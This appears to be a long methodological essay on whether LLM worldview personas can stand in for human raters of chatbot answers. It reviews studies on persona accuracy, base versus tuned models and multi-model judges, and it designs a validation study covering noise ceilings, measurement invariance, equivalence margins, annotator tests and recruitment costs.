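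Da Silva and colleagues compared every persona with the majority verdict of five annotators. They didn't test whether conservative personas agreed with conservatives, and a persona that accurately expressed a minority view would have scored lower. Politics may also have little to do with whether a street looks pleasant. Their results therefore don't show that personas are useless for representing groups. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that persona prompts predicted people's answers better than a prompt without a persona when those answers varied a lot, but worse when people mostly agreed.

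Personas can also look accurate because of what they all have in common. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1 received a full persona for each of 1,728 people and predicted their answers with an accuracy of 75.8 out of 100. Predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone scored 76.9. Once the researchers subtracted each question's human average from both the real and the predicted answers, the two correlated at only about 0.21. A worldview panel needs the same test. If its ratings no longer match people's after each answer's average rating is subtracted, they reflect which answers are generally popular but give little information about who likes them.

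### Better at repeating than at matching people

Simulated samples can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The research blog post *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 paper in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 simulated ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, then checked how well the results replicated within each kind of sample.

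When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, 59% of the consistency checks passed. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86%, almost the same as the 87% for people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every simulated condition, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved consistency.

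A bias shared by all the personas would also produce stable results. Creating varied personas first gives each wave a similar mix, which steadies the sample's averages, but the model's picture of what people think of plant-based meat is the same every week. If that picture is wrong, repeating the survey would make a company more confident in a wrong answer. The paper covers consumer opinions, and its steadiest results were for demographics and broad preferences. Product perceptions and relationships between answers were less stable, and rating a chatbot's answer is more like these than like reporting demographics or broad preferences.

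### Whether assistant training is to blame

Nearly all of these studies used models trained to be helpful assistants. *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang's doctoral dissertation (2026), argues that using such models is the mistake. A base model has learned to continue text written by an enormous number of people, which Kang calls a "mixture of voices". Further training narrows the mixture to one helpful speaker, so an assistant model told to act as a libertarian gives an assistant's interpretation of how a libertarian ought to behave. On this view, studies that blame language models in general for failed simulations have tested only the wrong kind of model.

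Kang tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on five collections of conversations, having each model write the human's next turn. The base models wrote text that was more varied and closer to what people had written. In one task, the simulated user had a private list of travel preferences. When the assistant opened by asking how they were, the person and the base model only returned the greeting, but the tuned model said it wanted places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Across models, tuned simulators expressed between three and seven times as many preferences per message as people did.

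A libertarian persona that finds a threat to freedom in every answer may be making the same mistake, treating its description as a list of things to display. But the tuned and base models in Kang's experiment differed in their prompts as well as their training. The tuned models received an instruction to simulate a user, while the base models received only the conversation to continue. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the training and how much from the instruction.

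Kang also has survey evidence. Base models wrote long first-person life stories, which the researchers matched to real survey participants by demographics. Given a story as opening text, the models reproduced participants' answers to three Pew surveys more closely than earlier persona methods did. With longer, more consistent stories written as interviews, the models also reproduced differences in how Democrats and Republicans judge each other. This is the best argument that a single model can produce viewpoints that are more than variations on its own.

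Other evidence supports part of the reply. In the studies by Occhipinti and Amin and their colleagues, instruction tuning exaggerated some group differences and increased some models' bias, though tuned models judged texts better. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting a trained model's overconfident probabilities removed most of its disadvantage against the base model, but errors in the order of the groups remained. So some of what Kang attributes to using the wrong kind of model is overconfidence, which a researcher can correct without replacing the model.

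Base models are also harder to use. *The Chameleon's Limit* left them out because they can't reliably follow a persona instruction. Kang's life stories avoid this problem, but a story adds a job, a family and a hometown to the worldview, and any of these could affect a rating. A researcher would need many stories for each worldview and a way to choose a realistic mix. Base models also have shared biases, as Kang acknowledges, inherited from their training text. If that text misrepresents religious people, every religious life story will draw on the same distortions. Kang didn't test base models as raters of AI answers, so for a worldview panel the reply is a promising hypothesis.

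### Using several models

Having several models play the personas would reveal results like the Collectivist–Globalist correlation that depend on one rater. It removes less error than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine model judges made mistakes on the same items, and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

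independent judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand such judges would still be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. These judges played no personas and the items had correct answers, but the estimates of social norms and group judgments that Strimling and Amin and their colleagues collected showed the same limit.

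Giving each persona to a different model can also distort the results. If Mistral plays the Libertarian and Llama plays the Globalist, Llama's generous ratings will look like globalist approval and increase the penalty for disagreement. Roytburg and Ippolito avoided this by rotating their models through the personas. In a worldview panel, every model should play every persona so that the researcher can subtract each model's general harshness or generosity before comparing worldviews. Any remaining disagreement between models about a worldview shows the researcher which ratings to check with people first, although models that agree may share a mistake.

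### Asking in the third person

An easier remedy is to ask the model to predict a person's answer instead of playing that person. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared the two formats on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. One prompt told the model to answer as if it were from a given country, and the other asked how someone from that country would answer. The researchers measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers. They then measured how much each prompt reduced that distance compared with the model's default answer in English.

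| Model | Reduction with persona prompt | Reduction with third-person prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The third-person prompt did better for three of the four models, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini it did better in all 13 combinations of language and country. It also moved every model further from its default answer, which suggests that a model's own outlook affects its answers less when it predicts a person's response than when it plays that person.

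The gains are small next to starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37, but the measure leaves little room for improvement because the model gave a single answer, which can't match a spread of opinion. If people divided evenly among five ordered options, even the best single answer would be 0.30 away. The comparison may also understate the benefit of forecasting, because every prompt, including the third-person one, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to its own view if it was unsure.

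These results compare countries rather than worldviews, however, and the improvement was largest where national differences are well known, especially on religion. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 improved only slightly, and Qwen's forecasts were further from people's answers than its default was. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, well-known contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar populations. Many differences between libertarians and other conservatives are fine distinctions too.

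A third-person question also gives the model no new information about the group, so it can't correct a mistaken picture that all the personas share. It is still worth trying because it takes little work. willjgriff could replace the role-play with a question about how a person holding the same values would rate each answer, then compare both formats with the human ratings already collected for a first indication of which comes closer.

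## The comparison with human raters that would settle the question

willjgriff's human ratings can give only a first indication, because the participants matched their personas loosely and each group supplied about two ratings per answer. A study built to decide the matter would still have people and personas rate the same answers. But it would measure people's values more carefully, collect more than ten times as many ratings, and add controls to show whether a persona agrees with people because of the values in its prompt or for some other reason.

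### Matching people and personas

Before collecting any data, the researcher has to decide whether the personas should match individual ratings, a group's mean judgment, the spread of its ratings, or a ranking of chatbots. The group's mean judgment of each answer is the best main target, because a single persona score can't represent more than that and a bridging score is built from such scores. Without a fixed target, a researcher whose personas don't match the group's mean judgments can look for another measure on which they do well. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė guarded against this in their audit of simulated employees by choosing their measures and the weight of each before querying any model.

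People then fill in a values questionnaire before they see any answers, because someone who has just given low marks to five answers in favor of higher taxes may describe themselves as more libertarian than they otherwise would. The Portrait Values Questionnaire would work, with some added questions about political beliefs. The cut-offs for joining a group should be stricter than willjgriff's. Everyone's full scores are also worth keeping, because a libertarian persona that works as intended should agree more with committed libertarians than with mild ones.

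The personas come from the same questionnaire. A fixed template turns each group's average answers into sentences, such as one describing how much the group cares about making its own decisions. The template doesn't name the worldview and includes no rule about when to give a 1 or a 2. Comparing it with a second version that adds the name would show how much of any caricature the name causes.

The researcher should also try a second wording of the profiles. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė rewrote their structured profiles as prose, leaving out two details, the new ranking of models by realism had a correlation of only 0.51 with the old one.

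### The answers and the scale

The study needs about 60 questions, each with one chatbot answer. The questions should be new, because the rater model might have seen people's reactions to questions already online during training. One answer per question is better than three, because three answers to the same question would be similar and provide less evidence than answers to three unrelated questions. Some questions should divide the human groups and others should not, to test whether the personas disagree where the groups agree.

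Each person rates ten answers chosen at random, which keeps the groups' averages comparable.

People and personas get the same instructions and the same labeled five-point scale. They should also see the answers they rate in the same sets and order. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that splitting a questionnaire into separate requests changed five models' answers substantially, even though every request repeated the profile. A simple solution is to give each persona the same sets of ten that the members of its group received, in the same order.

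### Controls

The comparison should also include a model with no persona, rating all the same items. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model given a libertarian persona could likewise predict a libertarian's ratings better than another libertarian's ratings do, even if the persona prompt contributed nothing.

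The prompt's effect also varies by model. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, adding a full employee profile raised realism by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered it by 0.02 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having several rater models play every persona would help account for this variation, as well as reduce the risk of mistaking one model's quirks for a worldview.

The most informative control is to have people do the same task as the personas, rating answers as someone with a different worldview would. This resembles the ideological Turing test, in which a person argues for a view they oppose and tries to convince a judge that they hold it. In an experiment described in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), half the participants argued for a position they opposed, in a debate or in writing, and earned rewards for convincing the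 judge.

For a rating study, the reward should depend on how closely the imitator's scores match the real group's, because a judge who shares the popular caricature of libertarians may find an imitation of it convincing. Studies that treat simulated answers as valid because readers can't tell them from human ones have the same weakness. Hullman and colleagues describe several such studies.

Imitators and real members should also rate during the same weeks. In the debate experiment, the writing sessions took place months after the debates, so any difference between the two formats could partly reflect events in between.

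If the researcher assigns each imitator a worldview at random, some will get their own, and their answers can help show why imitators exaggerate. Graham, Nosek and Haidt found that liberals and conservatives exaggerate even when they answer as a typical member of their own side. If insiders exaggerate as much as outsiders do, the cause is the request to play a typical member, so a persona that exaggerates to the same degree doesn't necessarily reflect an outsider's picture of the group.

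### A matrix of personas and groups

The main analysis correlates every persona's scores with every group's average ratings. The researcher must first remove from both the effect of anything that everyone likes or dislikes about an answer. In an invented example, each of two personas expresses the opinions the other was meant to hold.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
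| Libertarians | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Collectivists | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Libertarian persona | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Collectivist persona | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each persona still correlates 0.80 with its own group, because everyone prefers A and B to C and D. The average ratings for the four answers are 4.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Subtracting these averages leaves libertarians at +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 and the Libertarian persona at −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so the correlation between them becomes −1.

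With six groups, the researcher subtracts the six groups' average rating from the human scores and the six personas' average rating from the persona scores. Here is part of an invented matrix after that step.

| | Libertarians | Nationalists | Collectivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian persona | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Nationalist persona | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.40 |
| Collectivist persona | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.55 |

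Convergent validity requires high numbers on the diagonal, where each persona is compared with its own group. Discriminant validity requires each diagonal number to be the highest in its row and column. The Libertarian and Collectivist personas pass. The Nationalist persona matches Nationalists better than the other two personas do, but it matches Libertarians even more closely, so its scores can't be taken to represent Nationalists in particular.

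The same matrix for human raters alone should be reported beside this one. If real Libertarians and Nationalists agree closely, an accurate Nationalist persona will match both groups, and the 0.40 is not a flaw in the persona. Comparing the two matrices would answer the question about overlap between those groups that willjgriff's results left open.

With 60 answers, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.59, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.35 could easily be chance. Testing all six personas together is more powerful. The researcher can calculate the average correlation for each of the 720 ways to pair the six personas with the six groups. If the correct pairing has a higher average than at least 95% of the others, the personas as a set distinguish the groups. But a strong economic axis could produce this result almost alone, so the separate rows still matter.

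### How noise limits the correlations

Even a perfect persona would not correlate perfectly with the average rating of a few people, because that average depends on which people were chosen. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation any rater could reach with the available human ratings.

It depends on how well two members of the same group agree. If r is the correlation between two members' ratings of the same answers, then the average of n members has a reliability of

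reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. It gives the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate sets of n members. The ceiling and the correction for noise follow from it:

noise ceiling = √reliability

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

The correction assumes that the persona's own scores are steady, which averaging over enough runs can ensure. The table uses an assumed r of 0.2, and its last column applies the correction to 0.28, the average correlation between willjgriff's personas and their groups.

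| Raters per answer | Reliability | Noise ceiling | An observed 0.28 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

willjgriff analyzed 572 ratings of 54 answers by six groups. That makes 324 combinations of answer and group, with about two ratings each if they were spread evenly. On these assumptions, the personas' average correlation with people would be about 0.48 without the noise, which is much more respectable than 0.28.

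The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.2 between two members of a group. If they correlate at 0.1, the corrected figure is 0.66, and if they correlate at 0.4, it is 0.37. The ratings were also spread unevenly across groups. If everyone rated the same number of answers, the 20 Collectivists gave about 3.3 ratings per answer and the 11 Libertarians about 1.8. Correcting with 0.2 then raises the Collectivist correlation from 0.21 to 0.31 and the Libertarian one from 0.47 to 0.84. The 0.84 is hard to believe, which suggests that 0.2 is too low for the Libertarians or that their 0.47 was partly luck.

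Correcting for noise also enlarges the margin of error. An observed correlation of 0.28 over 54 answers has a 95% range from about 0.01 to 0.51. After the correction, the range is 0.02 to 0.88, which is too wide to conclude much from a single group. The correction also doesn't help the Nationalist persona, because its correlations with human Nationalists and human Libertarians both rise and stay nearly equal.

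In a larger study, the researcher would not have to assume r. They could split each group's raters at random into two halves, correlate the halves' averages, and use the formula to find the reliability of the full group. They would have to subtract each answer's average from the ratings first, because the differences between groups are noisier than the ratings. If all groups share 60% of the stable variation in a group's ratings, then with 20 raters, a reliability of 0.83 for the ratings falls to about 0.67 for the differences, which lowers the ceiling for the matrix from 0.91 to 0.82.

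### Averages, spread and the use of the scale

A persona's ratings can correlate perfectly with its group's and still be a point too harsh, so the researcher also has to compare averages. Matching averages are weak evidence by themselves. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that people's average scores on personality questionnaires are often near the middle of the scale, and a model that answers by some crude rule will also score there. The human Libertarians, Nationalists and Globalists in willjgriff's survey averaged between 3.20 and 3.49, so a program that rated every answer 3 would have come within half a point of each group's average.

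Simulated and human raters can also have matching averages but different spreads. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports no significant difference between real and simulated respondents in the typical score on any part of a psychological questionnaire, but the variances differed sharply on every part. For a worldview panel, the researcher should therefore compare the share of 1s and 5s, the variation within each group, and the variation between groups.

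Measured variation between human groups includes sampling noise, which can make personas seem to exaggerate group differences less than they do. If the six group averages for an answer typically have a variance of 0.25, and individual ratings within a group have a standard deviation of 1.2, then with 20 raters per group about 0.07 of the 0.25 is noise. The real standard deviation between groups is therefore about 0.42 rather than 0.50, and personas with a standard deviation of 1.0 exaggerate the differences by a factor of 2.4 rather than 2.

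### Whether a rating means the same thing

A 2 from a person and a 2 from a persona are comparable only if both use the scale in the same way. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a standard model of how an answer to a question depends on something that nobody can observe directly, which here is the rater's opinion of the chatbot's answer:

rating = intercept + loading × opinion + noise

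The loading is how far the rating moves when the opinion changes by one step, and the intercept is the rating's starting level. Measurement invariance holds if a person and a persona with the same opinion are equally likely to give each rating. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings be the same for people and personas.

It could easily fail for worldview personas. When a libertarian's opinion of an answer drops by one step, they might lower their fairness rating by 0.8 points but their reasonableness rating by only 0.4. A persona that treats "unreasonable" as another word for "wrong" would lower both by 0.8. Its reasonableness scores would then measure disagreement, so comparing them with people's reasonableness scores would be a mistake even if the two correlated well.

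To test this, the researcher needs to ask each rater several questions about the same answer, such as whether it is fair, whether it is reasonable, and whether the rater would be content for a school to use it. The researcher can then use confirmatory factor analysis to estimate the loadings and intercepts for people and for personas, and to test whether they differ between the two groups.

The test can't distinguish a persona that stretches the scale equally on every question from one that holds stronger opinions. Asking personas and people to choose the better of two answers would help, because choosing doesn't involve a scale. If personas make the same choices as people but score the answers much further apart, they are probably using the scale differently.

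Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attempted an approximate invariance check but left it out of their score, because they often could not reliably fit the models behind it to samples the size of theirs. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) rejects such tests for simulated personalities altogether, on the grounds that human populations often fail them when compared with one another.

That objection is fair if we require personas to pass a test that people fail. It is a reason to run the same test between the human groups first. If Libertarians and Collectivists use the scale differently, a persona can hardly be faulted for differing from Libertarians by the same amount. But if it differs by much more, its scores can't replace the Libertarians' scores in a bridging score, which uses the raw numbers.

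### How close counts as equivalent

To show that personas and people are equivalent, the researcher must set a margin in advance and rule out any gap larger than it. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a real one. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. The personas pass if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

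Suppose a persona passes only if the 90% interval for its average gap from its group lies within a margin of 0.25 points. If the gaps on individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, then 60 answers give an interval of about ±0.13 points around the observed average. A persona that is 0.05 points too harsh on average passes because its interval extends only to 0.18, while one that is 0.14 points too harsh fails because its interval extends to 0.27. A conventional test would find no significant difference for either.

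The margin should depend on the decision. The best and worst of the six chatbots in willjgriff's larger run differed by 0.36, so a margin of that size would be useless for comparing them. Even a margin of 0.25 is nearly as large as the range of the three human averages in the survey. A researcher who needs a margin of 0.15 would need about 140 answers to give a persona with no average error an 80% chance of passing.

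Other measures need margins as well as the averages. The researcher could decide in advance that differences between personas may be at most a quarter larger than differences between groups, and that the correlations must reach a stated share of the noise ceiling.

### The alternative annotator test

Another approach is to test whether a persona would make as good a panel member as one more person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) provide a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people who have each rated the same set of at least 30 items, and preferably 50 to 100. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares both that person's ratings and the model's with those of the remaining people.

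Suppose three libertarians rate an answer 2, 3 and 4, and the persona rates it 3. If we leave out the person who gave a 2, the remaining human ratings are 3 and 4. The persona's typical distance from them (the square root of the average squared difference) is 0.71, and the omitted person's is 1.58, so the persona wins. It also wins against the person who gave a 4, and it ties with the person who gave a 3.

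Over all the items, the test calculates how often the model is at least as close as the omitted person, and how often the omitted person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats that person if

model's share > person's share − ε

by a statistically significant amount. The ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained, and 0.1 when they are ordinary crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once.

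They tried the test on ten collections of ratings with six models that are now old. On nine of the collections, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. The exception was a set of expert comparisons between chatbot conversations, which is closer to a worldview panel's task than most of the others.

Calderon and colleagues prove that when ratings are numbers, the ideal model under this test always gives the average of the human ratings. Such a model is always at least as close to the remaining people as the omitted person is. The test is therefore suitable for checking a persona against its group's mean judgment, but a persona could get a perfect score while reproducing none of the disagreement within the group.

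A model can also pass the test without distinguishing between items. In one of the datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a small Mistral model passed the test for consistency because its ratings were similarly skewed. Researchers should therefore also compare a libertarian persona with collectivist raters, a test it ought to fail.

The original test doesn't suit a study in which each person rates only ten answers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove the requirement that the same people rate everything. Their version repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then measures how much the replacement changes the agreement among the three. The permitted loss is

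permitted loss = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

If human raters' agreement is 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model passes if replacing one rater with it lowers agreement by no more than 0.075 in at least 95% of the resamples.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because when it is much lower, even random ratings can pass. Agreement within worldview groups may be close to that limit. In DICES-350, the set of chatbot safety ratings that Amin and colleagues also used, human agreement was 0.20. Including a rating from Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered it to 0.06, and only one of the 11 models tested, Gemma 3 12B, raised it.

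A persona study has to run this test separately within each worldview, because pooling the ratings would reward a persona for agreeing with the majority, whatever worldview it was supposed to have. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, a model that shared the larger group's views usually passed when the ratings were pooled, while one that shared the smaller group's views rarely did.

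Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter variant, which a model fails if it makes the ratings agree too much. A persona that always gives its group's average rating would pass the ordinary test but could fail this one. The ordinary test suits a researcher who wants the group's mean judgment, while the stricter one suits a researcher who wants each persona to behave like a single member of the group, including in how much it disagrees with the others.

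### What the study would cost

With six groups, 60 answers and 20 raters from each group for every answer, the study needs

6 × 60 × 20 = 7,200 ratings

At ten ratings each, that takes 720 people, or 120 per group.

Finding raters who hold the values would be harder than paying them. Only 5 of the 74 people in willjgriff's survey were classified as Globalists. At that rate, the researcher would have to screen almost 1,800 people to find 120 Globalists, and stricter cut-offs would raise the number. If the questionnaire takes ten minutes and the ten ratings another ten, then at £9 an hour the screening would cost £2,700 and the ratings £1,080. Having everyone then rate ten more answers as someone else would, after giving their own ratings, would cost another £1,080. The total is just under £5,000, before the recruitment platform's fees.

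In that second round, about 100 outsiders and 20 insiders would imitate each worldview. The outsiders would give nearly 17 ratings per answer, enough to compare with the persona's ratings on each answer. The insiders would give only about three, enough to measure how much they exaggerate on average but not to study particular answers.

The same 7,200 ratings could cover 120 answers with ten raters each, instead of 60 answers with twenty. This would lower the noise ceiling from 0.91 to 0.85, but the extra answers would more than make up for it. If a persona's true correlation with its group is 0.6, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.16 instead of 0.20. The larger set would also suit the test by Omar and colleagues, which usually needs about 100 items. In their simulations with 100 items, 88% of the models that were better than people passed, and fewer would pass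 with 60. The smaller set is better for studying disagreement within groups, since ten ratings per answer give only a rough estimate of the spread.

### Which results would favor which view

Sühr and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's principle that a good test puts a theory at serious risk of being refuted. Each side should therefore be able to say in advance which results would prove it wrong.

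The comparison would settle the question in favor of persona raters if the personas came within the margin of their groups' averages and close to the noise ceiling in the matrix. They would also have to match the group's average better than a few real members do. With 20 raters per answer, the researcher can check this by picking five at random and comparing their average, and the persona's score, with the average of the other 15. The personas would have to do better than both the model without a persona and the human imitators, and these results would have to hold for most of the rater models. If the model without a persona did just as well, supporters could still say that a model predicts people's ratings, but the worldview in the prompt would not have improved its predictions.

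Critics predict that a persona's answers will be closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the group's own answers. The persona should be wrong about the same answers as the imitators, and in the same direction, especially where the group's opinion differs from its reputation. If several rater models showed this pattern, it would be very hard to explain unless their personas reflected an outsider's picture of the group. The pattern would be much weaker evidence if insiders' imitations contained the same errors, because outsiders' ignorance could not then be the cause. Errors unlike any human imitator's would also count against using personas, but not as evidence of an outsider's picture.

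The conditional view requires that the errors be correctable. The researcher could measure each persona's error on five topics and use it to correct the scores on the sixth, repeating this with each topic as the sixth. If the correction brings the averages within the margin when they were outside it before, a small human sample is enough to make the personas usable for averages. If the correction fails on each new topic, every topic would need human ratings, and the personas would save very little.

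The result may well differ between worldviews, and a new worldview or a new version of the rater model would need its own test. The materials could be reused, however. Once a researcher has 7,200 human ratings and keeps them off the internet, the only cost of testing a new model against them is running it.

### What existing data can supply

Several collections of human ratings already exist, and PRISM is the closest to what this comparison needs. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants first described their values in their own words, then rated the models' answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. They held 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked them to spend about a third of these on something that mattered to their values and another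 third on something controversial in their community. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile.

PRISM can't supply a group's mean judgment of an answer, because participants wrote their own questions. Up to four models answered each opening question, and only the person who asked it rated the answers. With one rater per answer, we can't separate a group's view from an individual's or calculate the noise ceiling for a group average. The survey also doesn't include a standard values questionnaire. Participants' descriptions of their own values often mention honesty, hard work and empathy, which libertarians and collectivists might equally claim.

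The dataset could still support a test of individual predictions. A researcher could build one persona from a participant's description of their values and another from a different participant's description, then have both rate the four answers that the first participant rated. If the first persona predicts that participant's ratings no better than the second, the description of values isn't helping the model. With thousands of conversations, even a small difference would be detectable. The data have been public since 2024, so recent models may have trained on them, but that would help both personas about equally unless a model had memorized which description belonged to which ratings.

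One of PRISM's results suggests that the difference might be small. Before the conversations, participants said how important it was that a model be, for example, factual, creative or in line with their values. These statements were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task may explain this. But if people's stated preferences predict their reactions poorly, a persona written from those preferences will also predict them poorly.

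In the human data that Poole-Dayan and colleagues released for their benchmark, about 60 people rated the same answers to each question, an overlap that PRISM lacks. Their data don't include a measure of values that carries over from one question to the next, because the study grouped people by their votes on each question separately. The researchers might be able to invite participants back to fill in a values questionnaire, if they kept a way to reach them, but participants would then be describing their values after rating the answers.

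willjgriff's survey may be the cheapest place to start, because it already has a questionnaire, a set of answers and a working website. willjgriff plans to recruit more people, especially Globalists and Tech Optimists. More participants would reduce the noise, but they would not remove the personas' rule about giving a 1 or 2, or provide the missing imitators. It would take little work to add a page that asks each participant to rate a few answers as someone from the opposite group would.
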